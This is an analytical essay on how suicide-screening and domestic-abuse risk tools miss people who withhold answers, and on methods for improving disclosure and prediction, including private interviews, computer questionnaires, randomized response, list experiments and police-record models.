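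Many people will disclose suicidal thoughts if someone asks. In the Dutch survey by Mérelle and colleagues, 719 of 14,322 adults said they had seriously thought about ending their lives in the past year, and 348 of the 719 (48%) had told nobody. Yet all 348 reported these thoughts on a questionnaire from the public health service. People with frequent suicidal thoughts were more likely to have told someone, so the silent group was not mainly the most distressed. The survey will have missed some of the most secretive people, because 61% of those invited did not take part and 298 participants declined to answer the question about suicidal thoughts.

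The Johns Hopkins study shows the same thing in a hospital. The emergency department at first intended the ASQ for young people with psychiatric or behavioural problems, then extended it in 2017 to all patients aged 10 and over. Across both periods, 2,241 of 15,003 patients screened positive, and 1,229 of them (55%) had come for a reason other than suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The share was also 55% after the change.

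DeVylder and colleagues conclude that normal procedures would have missed all of these patients. That is probably too strong, since a doctor might well have asked a patient who came in with depression about suicide. But even among patients with no psychiatric complaint, those who screened positive returned for suicidal thoughts or behaviour at about seven times the rate of those who screened negative. The study had no information on later treatment, so it shows that screening identified young people at risk, but not that it protected them.

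After the change, the ASQ had flagged 60% of the patients who came back for suicidal reasons within three months, while the reason for their first visit had identified only 42%. Both figures leave out young people who concealed their suicidal thoughts at the first visit and never came back. As in the police studies, their "low-risk" results look correct.

The same weakness affects the high accuracy that researchers often quote for the ASQ. *Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting* gives sensitivities of 96.9% from the original study of children and 100% from a later study of adult medical patients. Both studies compared the four questions with a fuller assessment of suicide risk, which also relies largely on what the patient says. A patient who hides suicidal thoughts from both is therefore counted as a correct negative result.

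Results look much worse when researchers wait to see who attempts suicide. *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* (Aseltine, Sacco and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,653 young emergency patients for six months to two and a half years. Screening had flagged 181 (37%) of the 495 who later received treatment for a suicide attempt. Staff had never screened 12 of the others. The hospital gave patients who screened positive on the ASQ a second questionnaire, and did not count them as at risk if it rated their risk as low. Some of the patients whom screening missed may therefore have disclosed suicidal thoughts but been classified as not at risk.

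An algorithm that used past diagnoses, age, sex and insurance identified about half of the 495 while flagging the same number of patients overall. Both methods together would have found 306 of the 495, but with more false alarms. The algorithm did not depend on what patients said that day, but it relied partly on what they had disclosed earlier, since many of the diagnoses and suicide attempts in their records must have been there because a patient had talked to a doctor.

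A suicide screen can miss most cases even when a short follow-up leaves little time for suicidal thoughts to arise after the screening. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* (Goklish, Haroz and colleagues, 2026) counted only suicide attempts and deaths within 90 days of an emergency visit, among adults at an Indian Health Service hospital in the United States. The ASQ had a sensitivity of 18%. Of the 55 patients who attempted suicide or died, 41 had not screened positive at any visit in the preceding 90 days. None of the patients who died had screened positive in that period.

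This makes it harder to attribute the misses to long follow-up, but suicidal thoughts can appear within days. Nobody had tested whether the ASQ works for American Indian patients, who made up 98% of the sample, so unsuitable wording or distrust of the hospital may have contributed. The figures also exclude more than a third of the emergency visits because those visits had no recorded ASQ result.

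The ASQ missed most of the visits that were followed by a suicide attempt or death, but its negative results were still correct 99.7% of the time because those outcomes followed only 0.4% of the visits. Recording a negative result for every patient, without asking any questions, would have been correct 99.6% of the time.

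## Which ways of asking bring more truthful answers?

Soldiers admitted suicidal thoughts about four times as often on an anonymous form as on one with their names. An agency that wants to protect someone can't use an anonymous form, because it has to know who she is, but it can change who asks the questions, where, and in what words.

Victims' recorded answers seem to depend heavily on who asks. Myhill, Hohl and Johnson (2023), in *The ‘officer effect’ in risk assessment for domestic abuse*, analysed 118,512 DASH forms completed by about 3,000 officers in one English force, and estimated how much of the variation in each answer depended on which officer filled in the form. In ordinary surveys, the interviewer usually accounts for 1.5% to 3.2% of the variation, but the officer accounted for 7% on injury, 20% on strangulation and 29% on sexual abuse. Some of this may reflect the cases, since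 officers on different shifts or in different districts meet different victims. But that alone would not easily explain why the officer mattered about four times as much for sexual abuse as for injury.

The researchers also drew on about 580 hours spent with officers in six other forces. One officer asked a victim, "he doesn't control you, does he?" Another victim said that her partner had gripped and squeezed her throat, but the officer recorded "no" for strangulation. Some officers entered "no" for questions they had never asked. Helping victims to speak more freely would not correct answers that officers record wrongly.

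### Privacy and interpreters

Taking a victim into another room removes one reason to hide the truth, the fear that the abuser will overhear. The experimental evidence for this is thin, because researchers can't ethically randomize whether an abuser is present at an interview. Tourangeau and Yan's review of research on sensitive questions found that people admitted less when a parent was present, but that a spouse's presence made no consistent difference. The surveys they reviewed mostly covered ordinary couples and topics the spouse may already have known about, so they are a poor guide to an interview about a violent husband. A private interview takes little effort to arrange, and the case for it rests more on the obvious danger of questioning a victim in front of the abuser than on any trial.

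If a woman fears the officer rather than her partner, a promise of confidentiality may not reassure her. *Social-desirability bias*, an encyclopedia article on answers that people give to look good, reports that such promises can build trust but can also make people suspicious.

If the victim and the officer do not share a language, a relative often offers to interpret, but that relative may be the abuser or someone loyal to him. Sabri, Campbell and colleagues (2024) write in *Assessing risk for severe domestic violence and related homicides* that in-laws play a significant part in domestic killings in India. Even a mother-in-law may therefore be someone the victim needs to report. An independent interpreter removes the fear of speaking in front of a relative and should also reduce misunderstanding.

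The best evidence on interpreters' errors comes from medicine. *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (Flores, Abreu and colleagues, 2012) examined 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to American children's emergency departments. Of the errors made with a professional interpreter, 12% could have affected the child's care, compared with 22% of those made with an untrained one. The study did not test whether people disclose more through a professional. In a small community, the interpreter may know the victim's family, in which case the victim may prefer a stranger on the telephone.

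### Answering a computer

In audio computer-assisted self-interviewing, the respondent hears recorded questions through headphones and presses a key to answer. She does not have to say anything embarrassing to another person, and nobody else in the room can hear the question. The recording also helps people who read poorly and gives every respondent the same wording.

The best-known test is by Charles Turner, who was not involved in the DASH research. *Adolescent Sexual Behavior, Drug Use, and Violence* (Turner, Ku and colleagues, 1998) randomly assigned about 1,700 American boys aged 15 to 19 to answer by computer or on paper. On the computer, 5.5% reported sexual contact with another male, compared with 1.5% on paper. Reports of injecting drugs were also at least three times as common on the computer. The paper form was already private, so the difference between the computer and a face-to-face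 interview might have been larger still.

The researchers had no independent record of what the boys had done, so they assumed the higher figures were more accurate. That is reasonable for stigmatized behaviour, but such behaviour is also rare, and four boys in every hundred pressing "yes" as a joke would produce the same gap. The boys would have had to joke more on the computer than on paper, which is possible with teenagers using a new device.

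Trials that asked women about abuse have found smaller and less consistent effects. MacMillan, Wathen and colleagues (2006), in *Approaches to Screening for Intimate Partner Violence in Health Care Settings*, compared a face-to-face interview, a paper form and a computer among 2,461 women at Canadian clinics and hospitals. They found no significant overall difference in how many women disclosed abuse, although the women liked the face-to-face interview least. Hussain, Sprague and colleagues (2015) pooled the available trials in *A Comparison of the Types of Screening Tool Administration Methods*. The odds of disclosure were 37% higher with a computer than face to face. If 10% of women would disclose abuse to an interviewer, about 13% would disclose it on a computer.

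A trial in Toronto appears to show a bigger benefit, but it measured the benefit of asking at all as well as the benefit of using a computer. For *Computer-Assisted Screening for Intimate Partner Violence and Control* (2009), Ahmad, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues had women complete a computer questionnaire before seeing their family doctor, who received a printed summary. Doctors detected abuse about twice as often as in the comparison group, where women received ordinary care and the doctor might never have raised the subject.

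In a risk assessment, a woman who is embarrassed to speak may type the truth into a computer, but one who fears losing her children may still withhold it because she knows a professional will read her answers within minutes. Women who are distressed may also struggle to complete a questionnaire themselves. Evans, Xavier Hall and colleagues (2021), in *These Questions Have Everything That Happens to me*, gave a paper version of the Danger Assessment to 56 women at a support centre in Brazil. Five asked the researcher to read it aloud because they were too nervous to read it themselves, and the centre's staff had already excluded 21 other women who were in crisis.

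### Acts instead of labels

A question about a specific act does not require the respondent to decide whether what happened counts as abuse. Bonnie Fisher's *The Effects of Survey Question Wording on Rape Estimates* (2009) compared two surveys, each of more than 4,000 American college women. One described sexual acts and the use of force in explicit terms, while the other used the broader wording of the national crime survey. The explicit survey found that 1.7% of women had experienced a completed rape since the start of the academic year, compared with 0.16% in the other. It also gave women more prompts, so some of the difference may come from better recall.

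Separate questions also keep an opinion from obscuring a fact. The 1988 version of the Danger Assessment used one question to ask whether the man threatened to kill the woman "and/or" whether she believed him capable of it, so a "yes" could mean either. Campbell, Webster and colleagues' study of American homicides, *Assessing Risk Factors for Intimate Partner Homicide*, found that the odds of having been threatened with death were 14.9 times as high among the murdered women as among other abused women. For believing him capable of killing, the ratio was only 3.3.

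Specific questions can fail if people answer them too literally. One woman in Brazil hesitated when asked whether her former partner had threatened to kill her, because he had never used those words, though he had said he would run her over with his car. In the English fieldwork, a victim told an officer that her former partner did not "constantly" harass her, which was the word on the form, but then described at least two incidents, including one in which he waited outside a male friend's house. Both women were willing to talk, and a follow-up question would have been enough to correct their answers. A recorded interview can include one only if its designers foresaw the misunderstanding.

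### Marking the assaults on a calendar

The Danger Assessment starts with a calendar of the past year. The woman marks the approximate date of each assault and rates it from 1 to 5, where 1 is a slap or push that causes no injury or lasting pain and 5 is the use of a weapon. If an incident fits more than one description, she gives it the higher number. She then answers the yes-or-no questions, the first of which is whether the violence has become more frequent or more severe.

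Without the calendar, a woman has to judge from memory whether the violence is increasing, and people who are used to violence may not notice it getting worse. With the calendar, she recalls one incident at a time and can then see the pattern. Alliance for HOPE's *Danger Assessment Calendar* says the calendar is meant to improve recall and reduce denial and minimization. In the original study, which Campbell published in 1986, 38% of the women who had first said the violence was not increasing changed their answer to "yes" after filling in the calendar.

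This is the most direct evidence that a method can correct minimization, since the same women answered the same question twice. But the study had no comparison group that answered twice without a calendar. Asking again can suggest that the first answer was wrong, and some women may have changed theirs to please the researcher. The 38% also applies only to the questions about escalation. A "yes" to those adds a point or two to the score, which can move a woman just below a threshold over it but does little for one who has hidden everything. The figure also doesn't show whether the women who changed their answers were more likely to be attacked later.

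Women in Brazil found the calendar the hardest part of the form, and 26 of the 56 had questions about it. Some could not remember dates or had suffered several kinds of violence in one incident. One woman's partner had squeezed her finger until it swelled, and she could not find anything like that on the scale. Another said she had marked what she could remember but "Not all threats...not all attacks", and that she preferred to leave the past behind. Evans and colleagues suggest accepting approximate dates and having a trained professional help. A psychologist or social worker at the centre liked the calendar because women "get lost in time", saying they last saw the man a month ago and then describing something he did last week.

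The calendar depends on a woman's willingness to remember and report violence. If she has decided to conceal it, she can leave the year blank.

### Questions for a different population

Translating a form can correct misunderstanding, but even a perfectly translated question may be the wrong one to ask. *Danger Assessment for Immigrant Women* (2013) dropped some of the standard questions and added others. Its current form (Messing, Glass and Campbell, 2022) asks the woman to mark on the calendar when she was "abused", where the 1988 form said "beaten". The new word can cover more kinds of harm, but some women do not apply it to themselves.

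The developers put the standard questions and 12 new ones to 148 immigrant women in the United States and interviewed them again later. The resulting form had an AUC of 0.85 for severe new violence and 0.78 for any new violence, and it predicted both better than the standard version or the women's own expectations did. These results are among the best for any domestic abuse instrument, but they probably overstate the form's accuracy because the developers chose the questions and tested them on the same small group.

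The improvement does not show that the women answered more truthfully, because a form can also become more accurate by asking about dangers that the old one ignored. The same caution applies to a Kenyan version tested on 103 women in Nairobi's informal settlements. In *Risk for Severe Intimate Partner Violence in Nairobi’s Informal Settlements*, the question about guns became one about any dangerous weapon the man would use in a fight, including a machete, club or whip. Of the women who suffered severe violence over the next three months, 81% had said "yes" to it at the start, compared with 49% of the others. A question about having left him during the past year was left out because more than 80% of both groups said "yes", so even an honest answer did almost nothing to distinguish them.

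Sabri and colleagues adapted the form for India to cover danger from in-laws, which the original was not designed to assess. Ms. Magazine's *How Punjabi Sikh Advocates Reimagined Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2026) describes advocates in the United States reworking the assessment for a community where they found that women had trouble with the existing questions. Local advocates can spot confusing or missing questions that translators overlook. Testing whether their version also predicts violence better would require a follow-up study like the one in Nairobi.

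### DARA and the question "how often?"

DARA (Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment), the College of Policing's alternative to DASH, has 18 questions, many of which ask how often something happens instead of whether it happens. A woman who would say "no" if asked about constant harassment can answer that it happens sometimes, and an officer can see a pattern of control without writing a long note. The officer grades the case without adding up a score, so a false "never" cannot push a victim below a threshold, though it can still mislead the officer.

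*The Measurement of Domestic Abuse*, a report on a consultation about redesigning the crime survey for England and Wales, records a warning that survivors often struggle to count incidents. One suggestion was to offer broad choices, such as "once a week" or more often.

The College piloted DARA in parts of three police forces in 2017, while other areas kept their existing form. Wire explains in *Domestic abuse risk assessment* that the evaluators observed and interviewed officers and reviewed case files. The pilot did not assign areas to the new form at random, so the areas may have differed in other ways, and the College was evaluating its own form.

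| Force | Officers' grades agreeing with the researchers' before the pilot | During the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Sussex | 57% | 71% |
| West Midlands | 53% | 73% |

These figures come from Root (2018), *Five forces to test new domestic abuse risk assessment tool*. A later College of Policing press release, *Police better equipped to spot controlling behaviour*, reports increases of 25% and 38%, which appear to be the same gains of 14 and 20 percentage points expressed as relative changes. Even during the pilot, more than a quarter of the grades differed from the researchers'.

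Officers also recorded more controlling and coercive behaviour with DARA. Victims may have disclosed more, or officers may have written down more of what they heard. Either would be an improvement, and the second is plausible given the fieldwork in which officers turned "yes" into "no". But Myhill, who works for the College, and colleagues acknowledge that better detection of coercive control did not always lead to an appropriate risk grade. An officer who thinks only physical injury is serious can hear about years of control and still grade the risk as "standard".

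None of this shows that DARA predicts future harm better than DASH. The evaluators compared officers' grades with expert opinion, and the methods Wire lists do not include following victims to see who was attacked. Agreement with an expert is useful, but the expert may also be wrong. The NPCC argues that DARA's open questions get closer to what is happening, which is a claim about detection. SafeLives, which had not seen the piloted version, argued in response to the evaluation that any new form would have to fit the work of other agencies.

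A form can bring out many more true answers without ranking victims any better. In the worked example with 40% withholding, 48 of the 100 people in danger and 90 of the 900 safe people said "yes". Suppose a better interview raises the share saying "yes" by 16 percentage points in both groups, because many people who will not be seriously harmed have also been hiding real abuse. Then 64 people in danger and 234 safe people say "yes". Disclosures more than double, from 138 to 298, but the AUC stays at 0.69. The extra answers may be true and may help people get support for abuse that is not life-threatening, but they improve the prediction only if people in danger had been holding back more than everyone else.

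### Answers that nobody can trace

Stanley Warner's 1965 paper, *Randomized Response*, proposed a way for people to answer a sensitive question without revealing the truth about themselves. A device randomly chooses between two opposite statements. For example, seven out of ten cards in a pack might read "My partner has strangled me" and the other three "My partner has never strangled me". Each woman draws a card, keeps it hidden, and says only whether its statement is true.

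A "yes" no longer reveals what happened, because the interviewer does not know which card she drew. But the researchers know the proportions in the pack. If π is the true share of women whose partners have strangled them, then:

Share saying "yes" = 0.7π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.30 + 0.40π

If 34% say "yes", π is (0.34 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 10%. Among 1,000 women who follow the rules, the answers would on average look like this:

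| | Say "yes" | Say "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Strangled (100 women) | 70 | 30 |
| Not strangled (900 women) | 270 | 630 |

If police visited the 340 women who said "yes", they would find that 270 of them, or 79%, had never been strangled. They would also miss 30 women who had. This uncertainty protects the respondent. A higher proportion of the first card would make each answer more informative but protect the respondent less. With equal numbers of both cards, the answers would contain no information.

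A "yes" is weak evidence, since it raises the chance of strangulation only from 10% to about 21%. If an agency acted on it anyway, and women learned that a "yes" could bring a police officer or a social worker to the door, they would have a reason to say "no" whichever card they drew. Asking the same woman to draw 20 times would reveal the truth more clearly, and would therefore remove the protection the cards give her.

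The method is also less precise. With 1,000 respondents, a direct question answered honestly would estimate the 10% rate to within about two percentage points, compared with about seven for the cards. Matching the direct question's precision would take almost 16 times as many people.

The method is also vulnerable to people who ignore the rules. Suppose half of the 100 strangled women say "no" regardless of the card. The total saying "yes" falls to 305, and the formula gives an estimate of 1.25%. If half of them had lied in answer to a direct question, the estimate would have been 5%. If all 100 always said "no" regardless of the card, the formula would give −7.5%, an impossible result that would at least alert the researchers. The method therefore helps only if it persuades many frightened people to answer truthfully.

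Randomized response seems, on average, to persuade some people to answer truthfully. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2005) combined six studies in which researchers already knew the truth about each participant. With randomized response, 38% of the answers were wrong, compared with 49% using other methods. Many people still lied or misunderstood the instructions.

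A list experiment is easier to explain. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups and give the first a list of, say, four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle". The second group gets the same list plus the sensitive statement. Everyone reports only how many statements are true. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.0, the sensitive statement is true of about 10% of people. A woman who answers "two" has not revealed which two. But if she answers "five", she reveals that the sensitive statement is true, so researchers choose harmless statements that are unlikely to all apply to one person.

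Claire Cullen (2020), in *Method Matters*, used this technique to measure partner violence in Nigeria and Rwanda. The list produced estimates up to 39% higher than direct questions in Nigeria and twice as high in Rwanda. In Peru, Agüero and Frisancho (2022), in *Measuring Violence against Women with Experimental Methods*, found no overall difference, though the most educated women seemed to under-report when asked directly. None of these surveys had records of the violence to check against, and the method assumes that adding a disturbing statement does not change how people count the others.

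A police force could use a list experiment to estimate how much its risk forms miss. In the English force that Myhill and colleagues studied, 8.8% of DASH forms recorded strangulation. If a list experiment with similar victims suggested that the true figure was 15%, the forms would be missing about four in ten cases. The force would need thousands of participants for a usefully precise estimate, and would have to find out separately whether victims had withheld the answers or officers had failed to record them. The estimate would not identify which women officers should visit.

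## What can an assessor do when the answers stay unreliable?

Some victims will say nothing even in a private, well-worded interview, and the police still have to decide how to protect them. Neighbours may know what happened, and earlier incidents may be on file. If neither source helps, the assessor has to decide how much weight to give a blank or doubtful answer.

### Asking other people

Under Spain's Protocolo Cero, introduced by the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 5/2021* (2021), officers at an incident collect risk information when a woman says she will not make a formal complaint, or when they suspect she won't. Their report goes to the police station, where an officer uses it to complete the VioGén form. Without the report, that officer might have to assess the risk to a woman who never came in and about whom the police knew almost nothing.

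Officers have a guide with ten recommendations and a list of things to look for. They should talk to the woman alone, without even her children present, and never suggest an answer. They should also listen to witnesses and the suspected abuser, and look around the home. The list includes damage to the home, any attack on the woman's neck, weapons, threats of murder or suicide, jealousy, drug or alcohol abuse, and whether she has recently told the man she wants to leave.

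If the woman's later statement contradicts what she said at the scene, the assessor has to consider both accounts along with all the other evidence. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad notes that a risk assessment estimates the chance of another assault and does not prove that a crime took place. The distinction is sensible because a neighbour's account of screams may justify sending a patrol even if it is too weak to convict a man.

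Outsiders can corroborate some dangers more easily than others. Officers can see a broken door, and a neighbour can describe shouting, but only the couple may know about a rape or a strangling that left no mark. British officers also left the question about sexual abuse blank more often than any other, so an assessor may have neither an answer nor outside evidence on it.

No published study appears to have examined whether Protocolo Cero protects women better. Catalán Morcillo (2022), a police officer in A Coruña, wrote in *Claves de aplicación del Protocolo Cero en la operativa policial actual* that officers still had doubts about how to apply it. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad kept Protocolo Cero in force in the 2025 VioGén protocol.

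Another Spanish study, *Risk Assessment in Victims of Gender Violence* (Galera, Hernández-Romero and colleagues, 2023), compared police ratings with those of forensic experts in 95 urgent assessments in the Murcia region. The experts interview both the woman and the accused and read health records, injury reports and the police report. Police and experts agreed in 84 cases (88%) on whether the risk was high. Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77. Of the 11 disagreements, seven were cases that only the police rated as high risk and four were cases that only the experts did.

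This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The experts had read the police report, so an omission in it could have misled both, and nobody checked which women the men later attacked. The sample also included few women who denied being in danger, since 87% said they had felt in danger of death in the previous three months. The study therefore cannot show how well a second assessment corrects for a woman's silence about danger.

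### If she does not want anyone else questioned

Del Pozo Pérez argues for protecting women who do not want to complain, because fear, shame or economic dependence can stop them from recognizing their situation. Spanish courts can already grant a protection order when a prosecutor or a relative requests one, even if the woman objects.

This is a good argument for acting when the police have strong evidence of danger. But a woman who refuses may know better than the officer how her partner will react. A neighbour who speaks to the police may also speak to him, and he may assume she asked for help.

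Questioning others against women's wishes could also discourage women from calling the police. Suppose 100 women in danger call, and the police identify 48 of them from their answers alone. Talking to neighbours and relatives might raise this to 60. But if 20 of the 100 women then stopped calling, the police would identify 60% of the remaining 80, which is again 48. Nobody seems to have measured how many women would be deterred, so it is unclear whether the policy would help overall.

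It makes sense for officers to search their own files first, since this does not alert the man or his family. They can then ask professionals who already know the family, such as teachers or doctors, before approaching neighbours. They can ask each person what they saw or heard without revealing anything the woman told them.

### Predicting from police records

*Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested how much police could learn from records alone, using about 165,000 domestic abuse calls to Greater Manchester Police. After 11.8% of these calls, the police recorded a sexual offence or violence with injury between the same two people within a year.

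The researchers trained statistical models on 90% of the couples and tested them on the rest. One model used the DASH answers and the officer's grade. Another used only the previous two years of calls and crimes involving the man, the woman or both, and a third used both sets of information. The table gives results for random forests, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers weighted a missed violent case about ten times as heavily as a false alarm. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts and error rates.

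| Information used | Calls flagged | Violent cases identified | Flagged calls with violence within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's high-risk grade | 8.5% | 11% | 16% |
| Model using DASH answers and grade | about 50% | 67% | 16% |
| Model using police records | about 45% | 69% | 18% |
| Model using both | about 43% | 71% | 19% |

The models found far more violent cases than the officers did, mainly because they flagged about five times as many calls. When the researchers limited the DASH-based model to about as many flags as the officers made, violence still followed about 11% of the calls it rated as safe, compared with 11.5% for the officers. The records-based model did slightly better. Adding the questionnaire to the records helped a little, since the combined model found more violent cases with fewer flags.

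The questionnaire contributed even less in a second study, *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment* (Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza, 2022). The researchers reused the data from their 2019 test of DASH and built models from everything the police had on file, along with local statistics such as deprivation. For serious harm by a partner or ex-partner within a year, their model had an AUC of 0.748, compared with 0.567 for officers' grades. Removing all the DASH answers and grades changed the model's AUC by only 0.0001. The best single predictor was how recently the man had been involved in another domestic abuse incident.

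According to the paper, with the same number of high-risk flags, the model would identify 19.1% of the victims who later came to serious harm, compared with 3.7% for officers. The officers' figure is probably too low. Together with their reported false-alarm rate, it implies that they flagged about 2% of cases, but they actually graded about 4.2% as high-risk. Correcting this would raise their figure to 7% or 8%, so the model would find about two and a half times as many victims as the officers, rather than five times as many.

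Even then, about five in six victims the model flagged had no serious harm on record in the following year. That may be acceptable if a flag leads only to a phone call or a faster response. Grogger and colleagues propose using a model to decide which calls need further questions, much as doctors use a cheap test to choose patients for a more accurate one. When they tried the DASH questions as the second test, the questions identified very few of the true cases, so the police would need better ones.

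### What the records miss

Records omit violence that nobody reported. In a Spanish survey cited by Del Pozo Pérez, the police had learned of the violence in only 26.8% of cases. Of the women who gave reasons for not reporting it, 44.6% said they had not considered it important enough, and about 27% said they had been afraid. Minimization may therefore keep more violence out of police files than fear does. All the women in the Murcia study had come to the attention of the police, but 90.5% had suffered earlier abuse that they had not reported.

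A first call is also harder to assess from records. In Manchester, about a quarter of the calls that preceded violence were the first from that couple. The man may have a record involving someone else, and Spanish officers have to check VioGén for earlier cases involving either person. But this check cannot find violence that his former partners also kept from the police.

Some of the models' accuracy may come from predicting who calls the police rather than who gets hurt. As with VioGén, a test that relies on reported violence cannot distinguish between the two.

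### Counting fear and minimization as risks

An assessor can instead count signs of unreliable answers as part of the score. The Brief Spousal Assault Form for the Evaluation of Risk (B-SAFER), which Swedish police use, has ten items about the abuser and five about the victim's vulnerability. One vulnerability item covers inconsistent attitudes or behaviour, including minimization, denial and self-blame, and another covers extreme fear of the abuser. An officer who notices either sign can treat it as a reason for more protection.

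According to *Vulnerability Factors among Women Victimized by Intimate Partner Violence*, the items help police judge whether a victim is likely to take protective steps. A restraining order may do little, for example, if she excuses the man's violence and wants to stay with him. The items are not meant to detect lies. Critics worry that such items blame the victim. They are right to worry if an officer treats her attitude as the cause of the violence, but the officer can also use the same information to justify a measure that depends less on her cooperation.

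*The Influence of Victim Vulnerability and Gender on Police Officers’ Assessment* (Storey and Strand, 2016) examined 867 Swedish cases, 825 of them with female victims of male violence. Officers marked inconsistent attitudes or behaviour as at least partly present for 49% of these women, and extreme fear for 43%. The 49% figure does not show how many women minimized the violence, because the item also covers behaviour such as contacting the man despite a court order.

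Women whom officers considered at high risk of imminent violence scored an average of 5.2 out of 10 on the five items, compared with 2.2 for those considered at low risk. Officers' ratings were therefore associated with scores on the items, but this does not show that the items predict violence. Storey and Strand had no information on later assaults, and they call for studies that include it. Higher scores were only weakly associated with more recommendations for protection.

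These items can help when an officer has other evidence of danger. If a woman with a bruised neck says her partner was only playing, her answer suggests she may underestimate him. But a calm denial should not raise the rating by itself. In the original worked example, 90% of safe people say no, so a "no" would indicate greater danger only if more than 90% of people in danger also said no. If an officer treated every denial as proof of fear, no woman could show that she was safe.

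### What should "not known" count for?

The Swedish officers left extreme fear unrated for 17% of female victims and 33% of male victims. Storey and Strand suggest that men may be reluctant to talk about fear, or that officers may struggle to imagine a man terrified of a woman. The researchers counted the missing ratings as zero in the total scores. This simplified the analysis, but an agency that did the same could give a low score to a man nobody had asked about fear.

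Studies of DASH do not support adding a fixed number of points for a blank answer. In Grogger and colleagues' random forest, a missing answer about strangulation predicted more violence than either "yes" or "no", other things being equal. In the 2019 study of DASH, a missing answer to that question was not clearly different from a "no". Officers in different police forces may leave questions blank for different reasons, so a score for blanks that works in one force could mislead assessors in another.

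An assessor can instead estimate the total from the questions the victim did answer. If she answers 18 of the 27 DASH questions and says yes to 10, the same proportion of all 27 would give 15, which is above the usual threshold of 14. This is fairer than counting nine blanks as nine denials, but it assumes that she would say yes to the missing questions at the same rate, which is doubtful if she stopped when the officer asked about sexual violence.

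Officers could check whether the blanks might change the result. If a woman's form has 10 "yes" answers and 9 blanks, her true total could be anything from 10 to 19, even if all her recorded answers are correct, so the form does not show whether she reaches the threshold of 14. Someone should contact her again or look for other evidence before settling on a rating. Not every case would need this follow-up. In Manchester, the average form had 4.9 "yes" answers and 5.2 blanks, so its total would be only about 10 even if every blank should have been a "yes".

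A form can also require a minimum amount of information for its score to be valid. The forensic experts in Murcia used the EPV-R, a 20-item scale that requires either 12 completed items or six of the most informative ones. This rule prevents a nearly empty form from producing a reassuring score, but it does not detect false answers. A woman who answers no to every item would still meet the requirement.

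### When to raise a rating

Spanish officers can raise the risk level VioGén assigns, while British officers choose the grade themselves. Grogger and colleagues cite an inspection of 28 police forces in which ten graded fewer than 10% of domestic abuse cases as high-risk and three graded more than 80% that way. Differences in danger alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap, so officers need a clearer rule for choosing the grade.

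An officer has a good reason to override a formula when they have information it did not use. For example, they can reasonably raise the rating if the man is standing in the doorway while his partner answers, or if a neighbour has heard him threaten to kill her. But an officer who changes the rating because they think unemployment deserves more weight is adjusting for something the formula has already counted. If the developers chose the weights from thousands of cases, that change will usually make the prediction worse.

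Officers should also write down why they changed a rating. A force could then compare the cases whose ratings were raised with others that had the same original score. If recorded violence was no more common among the raised cases, either the overrides had added false alarms or the extra protection had worked. The force could tell which only if it knew what protection each victim had received.

### Measuring defensiveness

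Psychologists have long tried to measure how favourably people present themselves, and to correct their other scores for it. The best-known attempt uses the K scale of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a true-or-false questionnaire about personality and mental health. A high score on the 30-item scale may mean that someone is reluctant to admit ordinary worries and failings.

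Traditional scoring adds all or part of the K score to five clinical scales. The added points are meant to make up for symptoms that a defensive person left out. A K score of 20, for example, adds 20 points each to the scales for schizophrenia and psychasthenia (an old term for anxious and obsessive thinking), 10 to hypochondriasis, 8 to psychopathic deviate (a measure of antisocial attitudes) and 4 to hypomania.

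The correction fails if a high K score often comes from good mental health. A contented person can truthfully give many of the same answers as someone hiding distress, and the extra points then make the contented person look less healthy. People may also answer defensively because of their situation. Bathurst, Gottfried and Gottfried (1997), in *Normative Data for the MMPI-2 in Child Custody Litigation*, found that parents in custody disputes tended to present themselves defensively. This is unsurprising when they could lose their children, but it doesn't show which of them had something serious to hide.

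In *Evidence for Response Bias as a Source of Error Variance in Applied Assessment* (2010), McGrath, Mitchell and colleagues found only 41 studies that tested whether such scales make other measures more accurate. The evidence for using the scales was weak in personality assessment and employment, where there were enough studies to judge, but there were too few studies of forensic assessment to draw a conclusion. A later version of the test, the MMPI-2-RF, dropped the K correction but kept a version of the K scale as a warning about how to interpret the results.

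A scale of general defensiveness seems even less suited to a police interview. A woman may conceal that her partner strangled her but answer everything else honestly, readily admitting to bad moods and petty lies.

### Correcting the total

If an agency knows how often people give false answers, it can estimate how many are in danger without knowing who they are. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*, described the standard correction:

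True rate = (share saying "yes" + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example with 40% withholding, 13.8% of people say yes, sensitivity is 0.48 and specificity is 0.90. The formula gives:

(0.138 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.48 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.038 / 0.38 = 0.10

The formula recovers the true rate of 10% by removing the expected false alarms and then allowing for the people in danger who said no. An agency could use this figure to decide how many advisers to hire. But 52 of the 862 people who said no are in danger, and the formula does not help identify them.

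The estimate also depends heavily on the error rates. If the agency believed specificity was 0.88 instead of 0.90, it would calculate a true rate of 5%. Even with the correct error rates, a sample of 1,000 people would leave a margin of error of five to six percentage points either way.

To measure sensitivity, researchers need a group in which they have identified the people in danger by some better method. The measured figure may become outdated. Suppose that fear of social services grows and sensitivity falls from 0.48 to 0.40, while 10% of people remain in danger. The share saying yes drops to 13%. An agency that still used 0.48 would estimate that 7.9% of people were in danger and might conclude that its work had made people safer.

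### Refitting the tool

Developers can also refit a tool by recalculating its weights and probabilities from recent answers and known outcomes. They do not need to know how many people lied. In the worked example, 2.4% of the people who say no are in danger when everyone answers honestly. If 40% of the true "yes" answers become "no", that figure rises to 6.0%. Refitting accounts for the higher risk because it uses the actual outcomes of people who said no. The tool's estimates will again be right on average, but it will still separate dangerous cases from safe ones less well than with honest answers.

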